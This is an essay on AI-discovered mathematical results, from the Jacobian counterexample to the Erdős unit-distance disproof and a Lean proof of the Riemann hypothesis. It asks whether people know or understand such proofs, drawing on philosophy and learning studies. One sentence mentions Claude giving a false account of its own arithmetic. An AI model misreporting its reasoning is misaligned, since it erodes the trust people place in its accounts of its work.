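Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could regenerate the result from the idea. Tao's account does well by this standard. Someone who remembers to multiply a linear form by a quadratic, fix the resultant and take the right slice could rebuild the example with some patience, whereas hardly anyone could memorise the three polynomials and know what to do if one sign was wrong. Tao's account also does well by Alison Hills's standard, which is whether people can handle new cases.

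On 20 July A. Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples in three dimensions, in which a typical target can have any whole number of starting points from three upwards. David Speyer then explained these with a picture of tangent lines. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so if we name a point by a tangent and a distance along it, each point outside the parabola has two names. Alpöge's example uses a curve with three tangents through a typical point. The map from names to points has a determinant that is zero along the curve, and a third coordinate makes it possible to cancel this zero. The three tangents correspond to the three roots of a cubic, so Speyer's explanation seems closely related to Tao's.

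Gao extended Speyer's picture from curves to surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues. He found two new examples in four dimensions and two in five, in which a typical target has between five and twelve starting points. Anyone could produce counterexamples in those dimensions by adding unused coordinates to Alpöge's, but Gao proved that none of his four comes from a three-dimensional example in that way. One of the two in five dimensions is, however, a new four-dimensional example with an unused coordinate added. He says the main idea was his own and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing. By November, *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) had proved general facts about every possible counterexample. It also worked with cubics that have one root marked, which is what Tao's pairs are.

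Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen give a weaker explanation than these in *Jacobian Conjecture*. They list a few simple conditions that determine which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in the three polynomials, but leave the coefficients as an open problem. One condition is that *z* never appears squared. They seem to have got it by looking at the map, so it describes the example without explaining why the determinant is constant. They also mistakenly treat the two-dimensional conjecture as proved.

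### Why it is true and how Claude found it

We can't tell from any of these explanations how Claude Fable arrived at the map. It may have thought of factoring cubics, tried polynomials with a convenient symmetry until one worked, or done something nobody has considered. The map would work for the same reasons in each case. Alpöge didn't respond to a request for comment from Fortune, the magazine Roytburg was writing for.

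van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, takes up the question of the route directly. He has worked on the conjecture since 1985, and says it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, beyond the fact that he had used AI. So he looked for a way that someone could have found it without AI.

He starts from a simple fact about reversible polynomial maps, which is that none of their coordinates can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. Alpöge's third polynomial is *x*(2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*), so anyone who knows that the determinant is constant can see at a glance that the conjecture fails. Van den Essen therefore chose a third polynomial that also factors, *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, and looked for two others to go with it. Whenever he had a choice, he took the simplest option. He let *z* appear only to the first power, which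 makes the determinant a quadratic in *z*, and then dealt with its three coefficients one after another. In the end only one unknown number was left, and it had to satisfy

9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0

The only solution is λ = −2/3. The determinant is then −1/9, and the map is Alpöge's with the variables rescaled.

Van den Essen's route shows how a patient person with a good knowledge of algebra could have found the counterexample decades ago, much as a working model of the Antikythera mechanism's lost gears shows how someone could have made them. But he had already seen the answer. A former student pointed out that the third polynomial factors, and van den Essen chose his own after looking at Alpöge's. Someone without that help would have faced many other simple-looking choices, most of which presumably lead nowhere.

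Not knowing how Claude found the counterexample matters for some purposes but not others. A mathematician can use the counterexample anyway, but someone trying to predict which problem a model will solve next would want to know whether Claude had a geometric idea or got lucky in a large search. With Claude's addition of 36 and 59, by contrast, everyone knew why the answer was 95, and the researchers only wanted to know how Claude got it.

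### When the machine gives its reasons

The Jacobian counterexample came without an explanation, but two months earlier a machine had supplied a full proof. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if you place *n* points in the plane. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better with a finer grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If we shrink the grid until that distance is 1, we get about 8*n* pairs. Other numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, and with a good choice for each *n* the total grows like

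*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and the model proved that some arrangements do.

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger number systems, each of which forms a grid in many dimensions. Such a grid can be projected onto many different planes, leaving a shadow on each. The proof finds a huge number of steps from one grid point to another that have length 1 in every projection, then keeps only one projection, in which those steps join points exactly 1 apart. To make the steps outnumber the losses elsewhere, the proof needs an infinite sequence of number systems that grow in dimension without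 becoming too sparse, which number theorists already knew how to build.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and rewrote it. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes their version as "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". The steps of length 1 come from prime numbers that split into factors in the larger system, as 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) among the Gaussian integers. The model used many primes at once and had to balance their number against the growth of the systems. After reading the proof, Will Sawin of Princeton realised that high powers of the factors of a single prime would be enough, and the paper's worked example uses 101. The nine also found that an existing theorem would have made the model's balancing unnecessary.

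They could also say how large the improvement was. According to OpenAI, the original proof shows that some fixed exponent above 1 works but doesn't give its value. The short version by Alon and colleagues gives about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, and a separate refinement by Sawin gives 1.014. At *n* = 10¹⁰⁰, an exponent of 1.014 multiplies the number of pairs by about 25 compared with an exponent of 1, while the smaller exponent makes no noticeable difference. A theorem from 1984 rules out any exponent above 4/3, so there is still a wide gap between what has been proved possible and the upper limit.

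Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asks whether the proof taught mathematicians anything new about the problem. He answers "a moderated yes", because the proof shows that number theory has more to say about such questions than people had suspected. But the proof contains no powerful new geometric tools, which proving the conjecture true would probably have required. It would have been hard to judge this just from being told that the conjecture was false.

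Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, he thinks the first hints might be to look for a counterexample and to build on Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested adding a hint to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short, though he stresses that he is speculating. If he is right, an expert would need very little from the machine's proof to work out the rest. But even "look for a counterexample" was a valuable hint, because most people believed Erdős's conjecture, and Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.

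OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's written reasoning, which gives some evidence of how it reached the result. At one point the model wrote that the best arrangements might need very complicated algebraic numbers, which could be a source of counterexamples, and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." But Alon and colleagues couldn't tell why the model had used a more awkward type of number system than it needed, although one line mentions "nuisances" with the simpler type. Gowers also points out that a lot of thinking might go on behind each written step. Claude's false account of carrying the one is a good reason to take that possibility seriously.

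### Old ideas in a new proof

On 6 October OpenAI announced 377 more results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that governs how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. The important zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that they lie on its centre line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker and requires only that they stay some fixed distance from the edges. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University is quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

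Radziwiłł, Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology and other number theorists worked through the proof and had a good idea of what was in it within two weeks. Mathematicians had long expected that any proof would need new concepts, but this one used none. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Working through the proof therefore also showed that number theory's existing tools were stronger than people had thought. A program that only checked the steps would not have shown this, because recognising the older ideas requires knowing them.

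It helped that Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered some of the techniques the proof relies on, though they hadn't seen them used this way. The machine proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which followed in November, is far harder to read.

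## Do people know a theorem whose proof no one has understood?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had also found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. It follows that the gap between the number of primes up to *x* and the number that mathematicians expect grows hardly faster than the square root of *x*. For example, they expect about 78,628 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The gap is 130, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, calls this bound on the gap the best possible control over the count.

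Alpöge published no paper, only 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in total. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. He first wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this number a joke, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still more than anyone is likely to read.

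### What the computers checked

A formal proof can go wrong even if every step looks valid. It might rely on a hidden assumption, exploit a bug in the checking program or prove something other than the advertised theorem. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, went through all four within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

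Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not added an extra axiom to make the proof go through. Several programs by different people then rechecked the steps. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that one of them checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. Two of the programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

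No program can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it. Somebody has to read it. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is roughly this:

If ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not a negative even integer, then Re(*s*) = 1/2.

The formula −2(*n* + 1) covers the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function has no value. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The definition of ζ needs checking too. Loeffler and Stoll described the definition and the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), published 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit it. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

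The statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions came with the release, so they had no such history. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by removing one condition at a time. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. Some *L*-functions have infinitely many zeros with real part exactly 0, so these two statements would be false if the condition were "at least 0".

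Mistakes of this kind happen. In October, OpenAI submitted a formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is much shorter and easier to get right.

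### Reading the proof

A few days after the release, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." McBurnett (2026) quotes this in *After the heroes* and lists several attempts to find out why.

People already know the outline. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the proof into one hard estimate and two steps of a kind that number theorists understand well. The estimate bounds certain combinations of sums over the primes and their powers. Each zero of the zeta function or its relatives adds a wave to such a sum, and the further right the zero lies, the faster its wave grows. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave whose height grows like *x*^0.6. The estimate rules out such a wave by keeping the sums below about *x*^0.5 over long stretches of numbers arbitrarily far out. So no zero lies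 to the right of the line where the real part is 0.5. The zeros that matter come in mirror-image pairs across that line, so none lies to the left either.

The estimate is the difficult part. Its proof uses chains of about √*x* "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For *x* = 1,000,000, a chain has about a thousand lifts.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the whole proof in about 300,000 lines and a compact edition in about 76,000, so most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a central inequality, but that inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. McBurnett also mentions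 a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which specifies the steps it assumes without proof. Neither guide yet lets a reader follow the whole argument without relying on the code.

Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They evidently thought there was still more to learn about the proof after a computer had checked it.

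### A proof written by a person

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized hypothesis. The draft is 940 pages long, and Vakil (2026) describes it in *Hurried Announcement* as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been checking the proof for months, and Vakil wrote that it looked good so far. They had hoped to spend a year polishing it before announcing anything.

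Readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 25 November Masullo himself was saying the manuscript was far from ready. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these may be slips that a revision could fix. But the group also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so proving that step would itself prove the hypothesis. As of 30 November, the manuscript didn't prove that step.

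Masullo's draft has much of what Alpöge's code lacks, since he wrote it for other mathematicians and can tell them what he was trying to do. But an expert who knew him well read it for months without finding its main weakness. Masullo had to release the draft early, so the comparison is a little unfair to human proofs in general. Still, Alpöge's code establishes its conclusion without being intelligible, and Masullo's draft shows that the reverse can also happen.

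Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad's attitude comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Using an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt, he compares Alpöge to someone who finds a book containing a proof in an endless library and takes it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it. He later agreed with a critic that the comparison gives Alpöge too little credit for the search.

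### Four colours and "Simon says"

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed by hand that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map that needed five colours. Anyone could run the program again, but Enayat (2026) says in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that no mathematician could realistically work through the cases the way people normally read a proof.

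In 1979 the American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what kind of knowledge mathematics is. People had thought of a proof as something a mathematician could survey from beginning to end and know to be true by reasoning alone, but nobody had surveyed this one. People believed the theorem partly because they believed a machine had run correctly, and their evidence for that came from engineering and physics. Tymoczko concluded that they knew the theorem partly from experience, as they know the results of an experiment.

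Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about mathematicians on Mars. A genius called Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. He is so reliable that the other mathematicians accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form as an appeal to Simon, except that we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

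The main reply is that mathematics has always depended on experience in this way. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in 1980 that anyone who does a long calculation by hand has to assume she made no mistakes, and her evidence is her record of getting sums right. Paul Teller added that year that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so a computer only gives them a new way to check. The history of the four-colour theorem supports this reply. Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879 that anyone could survey, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. If relying on a fallible checker makes knowledge empirical, then belief in Kempe's proof was also empirical, and the evidence for it was not very strong.

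The reply extends Tymoczko's conclusion to nearly all of mathematics rather than refuting it. It gives us no reason to say that people don't know the four-colour theorem.

The Riemann proof is better checked than Appel and Haken's was in 1976, but less well understood. Appel and Haken relied on purpose-written programs that nobody had formally verified, but they had designed the argument themselves and could explain why checking those cases was enough. Claude seems to have supplied many of the Riemann proof's central ideas, and Alpöge has said that it "far outpaced" him towards the end. In that respect Claude is rather like Simon, but people don't have to take Claude's word that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

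The length of the code alone doesn't make the case unusual. Anthropic reports that in another project, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean to check Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody could read those either, but mathematicians have had a proof of the theorem written by and for people since the 1990s.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

In December the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible. For most of history, they say, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could pass these on to others. A proof justified belief by giving people reasons that didn't depend on testimony, because in principle anyone could check it alone.

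De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why these proofs still work is that someone could in principle write them out as formal proofs, which is why many people regard formal proofs as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the recent surge in unreadable formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

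De Toffoli and Duede's point about testimony applies to someone who has only read about the Riemann proof in a newspaper. It applies less to a mathematician who downloads the code and runs the checkers herself, because she relies on her computer and the people who wrote the checkers, not on Alpöge or Claude. De Toffoli and Duede could fairly say that running the checkers is different from seeing for herself that each step follows. But they concede that mathematicians in practice rely on one another for results outside their own fields, so the advantage they claim for intelligible proofs is that a person could check them in principle.

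In principle, a person could check the Lean code too, since every step applies an explicit rule. At a minute per line and eight hours a day, the original would take about 97 years and the compact edition about five months. These figures are probably much too low, because one line of Lean can stand for many steps. Even so, the obstacle is time, not the nature of the proof. Someone who finished would probably still not know why the hypothesis is true, but she wouldn't need to know that to be justified in believing it.

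Before the proof was checked, computers had already confirmed that more than ten trillion zeros lie on the line, but few mathematicians would have said they knew the hypothesis was true. They had good reason to be careful. The expected number of primes up to *x* is higher than the actual number for every large *x* that anyone has checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that this order reverses infinitely often. The first reversal is probably near 10^316, far beyond any direct count. A proof rules out such surprises whether or not anyone has understood it, and the checkers would almost certainly have rejected the code if it had contained a false step.

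So De Toffoli and Duede's argument shows that people lack understanding, not knowledge. Mathematicians who know how the checking was done know that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Restricting "proof" to something intelligible is mainly a decision about a word, and it would mean that people know a theorem nobody has proved. In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sunshowers (2026) similarly says that the purpose of a system like Lean is to separate the validity of a statement from people's understanding of it.

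In November, however, Alpöge released code with parts that perhaps no person had understood. This was a change even from the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra. That proof fills thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and probably nobody has ever understood all of it, but each part had at least one author who understood it.

In his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", the American mathematician William Thurston gave the best-known account of why that matters. He wrote that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one part of this. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Thurston therefore supports De Toffoli and Duede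 on what mathematics is for, but he also treats knowledge and understanding as separate.

Thurston had learned this partly from his own early career. In the 1970s he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and published them in a form that outsiders found hard to absorb. Although his results were correct, other mathematicians began to leave the field, and some advised students to avoid it because he was "cleaning it out". In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent much more time explaining how he thought, and many more people joined in.

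### What is left to find in the code

People can use the theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a quick test for whether a number is prime. It is guaranteed to work if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. With a later improvement by Eric Bach, the test requires a simple calculation for each whole number up to 2(ln *n*)², which is about 106,000 calculations for a number *n* of 100 digits. Other tests already had an unconditional guarantee, but now Miller's has one too, and a programmer can rely on it without reading the Lean proof.

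In 1999 the mathematician Yehuda Rav imagined people getting all their mathematical knowledge this way, from a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could tell them whether any statement was true. Enayat uses the example to explain Rav's view that a proof's value lies largely in its methods, constructions and connections to other problems. People who had only the machine's answers would lose all of these. Claude's proof is more useful than an answer from PYTHIAGORA because the methods are in the code for anyone who can extract them.

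Within ten days of the release, the company Axiom had already extended the method to the Riemann hypothesis for whole families of number fields, although McBurnett notes that the extension still depends on three published theorems. Axiom needed the argument as well as the theorem to do this. Mathematicians would also like to know whether the proof needs long chains of theta lifts or whether Claude happened to find that route first.

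Readers of the code can test much of what they think they have found, which few interpreters of other artefacts can do. In one check recorded in the atlas, a computer confirmed that the later steps give the Riemann hypothesis if the hard estimate is assumed. Someone who thinks a lemma is unnecessary can delete it and see whether the rest still compiles. But a failure would show only that the proof uses the lemma, not what the lemma contributes, much as Jonas and Kording could find transistors that *Donkey Kong* needed without learning what they did. Checking the proof in Lean also doesn't explain why the ceiling on the sums holds. A reader has to find an idea that makes the ceiling seem natural, and if she does, she may be the first person to understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

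## Do people understand an idea less well when they reconstruct it than when they discover it?

Someone who works out from Claude's code why the Riemann hypothesis is true might understand it less well than if she had found the proof herself. The derivative objection assumes something like this when it ranks second-hand knowledge below discovery. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget similarly wrote in 1970 that teaching a child something too early keeps the child from inventing it, and therefore from understanding it completely. Researchers have since tested parts of this idea with wooden ramps, stone tools and simple computer games.

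### Teaching children to run a fair test

In *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction*, Klahr and Nigam (2004) studied 112 children aged 8 to 10. Each child had two ramps and could change each ramp's steepness, length and surface, and the type of ball that rolled down it. To find out whether steepness affects how far a ball rolls, a child should make one ramp steeper and keep everything else the same. Most children changed several things at once, so they couldn't tell which one had made the difference.

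An experimenter then showed half of the children some good and bad experiments, and explained why only the good ones could answer the question. The other half went on designing their own experiments, with no examples, explanations or comments. Eight children had needed no help from the start. Among the rest, 40 of the 52 taught children (77%) could now design at least three fair tests out of four, compared with 12 of the 52 who worked alone (23%).

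A week later, a different experimenter asked the children to criticise two science-fair posters, one on whether holes in a ping-pong ball affect how far it flies and the other on whether boys or girls have better memories. If Piaget was right, the few children who had worked out fair testing for themselves should have done better than those who had learned it from the experimenter. The children who had worked it out made 13.8 valid criticisms on average, and the taught children who had mastered it made 12.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. Children who hadn't mastered fair testing made eight or nine, whichever group they were in.

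This counts against Piaget, but the comparison is a little unfair. Klahr and Nigam could assign children to a group at random, but they couldn't choose who would master the method. The 12 who succeeded alone were probably among the ablest, so the taught children did well to match them. Ability might also explain why the children who mastered fair testing criticised posters better than those who didn't. We can avoid both problems by comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other. From the published averages, the taught children made about 11.5 criticisms each and the others about 10.2, a gap that could be due to chance. So teaching more than tripled the number of children who could design a fair test, with little visible effect on how they judged other people's experiments and no sign of the harm that Piaget predicted.

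The children who worked alone had only one session, and they got no sign that a test was unfair, because the balls roll just as well in an unfair test as in a fair one. Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, studied children of the same age for longer and concluded that direct instruction was neither necessary nor sufficient for lasting mastery. Children who meet such problems repeatedly over several weeks can work out the method for themselves. The two studies are compatible, because a teacher makes a big difference to what a child can learn in an afternoon but less over a term.

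### Flint, paper planes and baskets

The taught children had someone to explain the method, which most people who study an artefact don't have. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) tested how much difference an explanation makes. In the experiment, 184 adults learned to make the oldest known type of stone tool, a sharp flake struck from a lump of flint with another stone. Everyone had flint and a hammerstone to practise with. One group saw only the flakes that their tutor had made, and a second could also watch the tutor at work. In the other three groups the tutor could help, in one only by slowing down and adjusting the learner's grip, in another also by gesturing, and in the last also by speaking. After five minutes of learning, each person made as many good flakes as they could. They then became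 the next person's model or tutor, except in the group that saw only flakes.

These are the estimates for people who learned directly from a trained experimenter, or from the experimenter's flakes:

| What the learner had | Total quality of flakes | Usable flakes | Chance that a blow made a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 13.0 | 15.8 | 3% |
| A tutor to watch | 15.7 | 18.3 | 4% |
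| A tutor who could adjust their grip | 15.4 | 19.6 | 6% |
| A tutor who could gesture | 19.8 | 21.7 | 7% |
| A tutor who could speak | 23.6 | 25.2 | 10% |

Watching helped very little. A blow with a hammerstone is over in an instant, and the result depends on exactly where it lands and on the angle of the flint's edge, which are hard to see. A tutor who could speak could tell the learner about the angle, but each learner passed on less than they had heard. By the fifth person in a chain, people with a talking tutor did about as badly as people who had only flakes to study.

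The differences in the table are also uncertain. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, which reports a later experiment, points out that only six to eight learners in each group had a trained tutor. Morgan and colleagues themselves note that flint-working takes years to learn and that more practice might have brought the groups closer together.

With easier objects, people can learn a lot without a teacher. In *Social learning mechanisms and cumulative cultural evolution*, Caldwell and Millen (2009) divided 700 people into 70 groups and asked them to build paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible. In this kind of experiment, newcomers replace the longest-standing members one at a time, so each group has several generations (Caldwell and Millen, 2010, *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*). Some newcomers could watch others fold, some could get advice,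 and some could only look at finished planes. Later planes flew further than earlier ones in all of these conditions, including when people saw only finished planes.

Paper aeroplanes are an unusually easy case, because most people have made one before and can see the folds. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton (2015) used a less familiar task, giving people five minutes to make a basket from up to 13 materials and carry as much rice in it as they could. Ten people made six baskets each without seeing anyone else's. Another 180 people worked in chains of six, and each person could either inspect the earlier baskets, watch someone build one, or get spoken advice.

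Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly comparing finding something out alone with learning it from an artefact. People who worked alone improved with practice, and so did the chains in which each person saw only finished baskets. Zwirner and Thornton found no significant difference between any of the groups in how much rice the baskets carried, although with only ten chains or individuals per group they could have missed a moderate one. The baskets did differ clearly in strength. Excluding the first basket in each series, 14 of 50 broke in the chains that saw only finished baskets, 15 of 50 broke among people working alone, and only 1 of 50 broke in the chains with advice. An adviser can point out things a finished basket may not show, such as which part nearly gave way.

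The people who saw only finished baskets changed the materials more than the other groups did, so they were not simply copying. People who knew how well the previous basket had done changed more when it had done badly, so this information seems to matter. In Wasielewski (2014), *Imitation Is Necessary for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in an Unfamiliar, Opaque Task*, people built devices from reeds and clay to support a weight, and groups that saw only finished devices didn't improve. Zwirner and Thornton point out that nobody had told those groups how much weight the earlier devices had held. The task may also have been harder to understand by looking, so the missing scores may not fully explain the result.

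### A faster wheel that nobody understood better

People can also improve a thing without understanding it any better. In 2019 the French researcher Maxime Derex and his colleagues had students in Lille adjust a wheel to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes held a weight that could go in any of 12 positions. That makes 20,736 possible wheels, and each student could test only five. The students worked in chains of five, and each one after the first saw the last two wheels that the previous student had tried and how fast they had gone.

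The wheel's speed depends on two things. It turns more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when the top and right-hand weights are further out than the others. To measure how well students understood this, the researchers showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether they would be equally fast. Someone who guessed would get about 3.3 right on average.

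The average speed of the wheels rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 146 for the fifth, close to the maximum possible of about 154. But the average test score barely changed, from 4.6 for the first students to 4.5 for the last. The last students could make a nearly perfect wheel without being able to say much about why it was fast. This supports Luciano Floridi's view that someone who knows how a thing works must be able to explain it correctly as well as reproduce it.

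The first students in each chain had no one else's wheels to study, and they understood the wheel no better than the last ones did. So this result doesn't show that people who build on others' work understand less. Neither group understood the wheel well, probably because five trials were too few to separate two causes.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two causes. Students who received a theory about keeping the weights near the axle understood that effect better than students with no theory, but understood the effect of balance less well. Students who received a theory about balance showed the reverse. Both groups had tested only the kinds of wheel that their theory recommended, so they had little chance to notice what it left out. Someone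 who reads another person's explanation of a neural network could easily make the same mistake.

Olivier Morin, who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that imperfect understanding isn't the same as none (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*). The students avoided settings that were bad for both reasons, and they did better than chance on the test. They knew something about wheels, but they didn't learn any more from the faster wheels they inherited.

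### Go players after AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to try to surround territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go is a good test of what people learn from a machine, because professional players have recorded their games for decades and we know when the machine arrived.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move they chose and after the best move available. If the best move gave a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. The average score hardly changed in the 66 years before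 AlphaGo, then rose sharply.

Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers found the first move that departed from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, this move came earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, so they were usually slight mistakes. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09.

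Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved simply by memorising the program's moves. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before by then. Players also responded better when an opponent first departed from the program's line, which a player who had memorised only that line would struggle to do. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games that a program had played against itself, dated to just before AlphaGo's arrival. If people had been copying such games, their moves should then have looked less original, but the trend barely changed.

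These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. A player could still have memorised KataGo's second choice, or picked up a general habit from studying the program. But a habit that works in unfamiliar positions is part of what Alison Hills means by understanding. The other part is being able to explain why the moves were good, and the records don't show whether the players could do that.

Copying probably accounted for some of the gain. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared 749,190 moves with a program's suggestions. After such programs came out, players made fewer and smaller errors, and their moves matched the program's more often. They improved most early in the game, when moves are easiest to memorise.

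Go players seem to have learned more from a program's analysis than from its moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 1.3 million moves and found that professionals' play improved after they could see how a program evaluated a position, but not when they could see only its moves. The essayist Henrik Karlsson notes that the improvement came about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the release of Leela Zero, a program that anyone could download. Players could enter any position and see which moves the program was considering and how it rated them.

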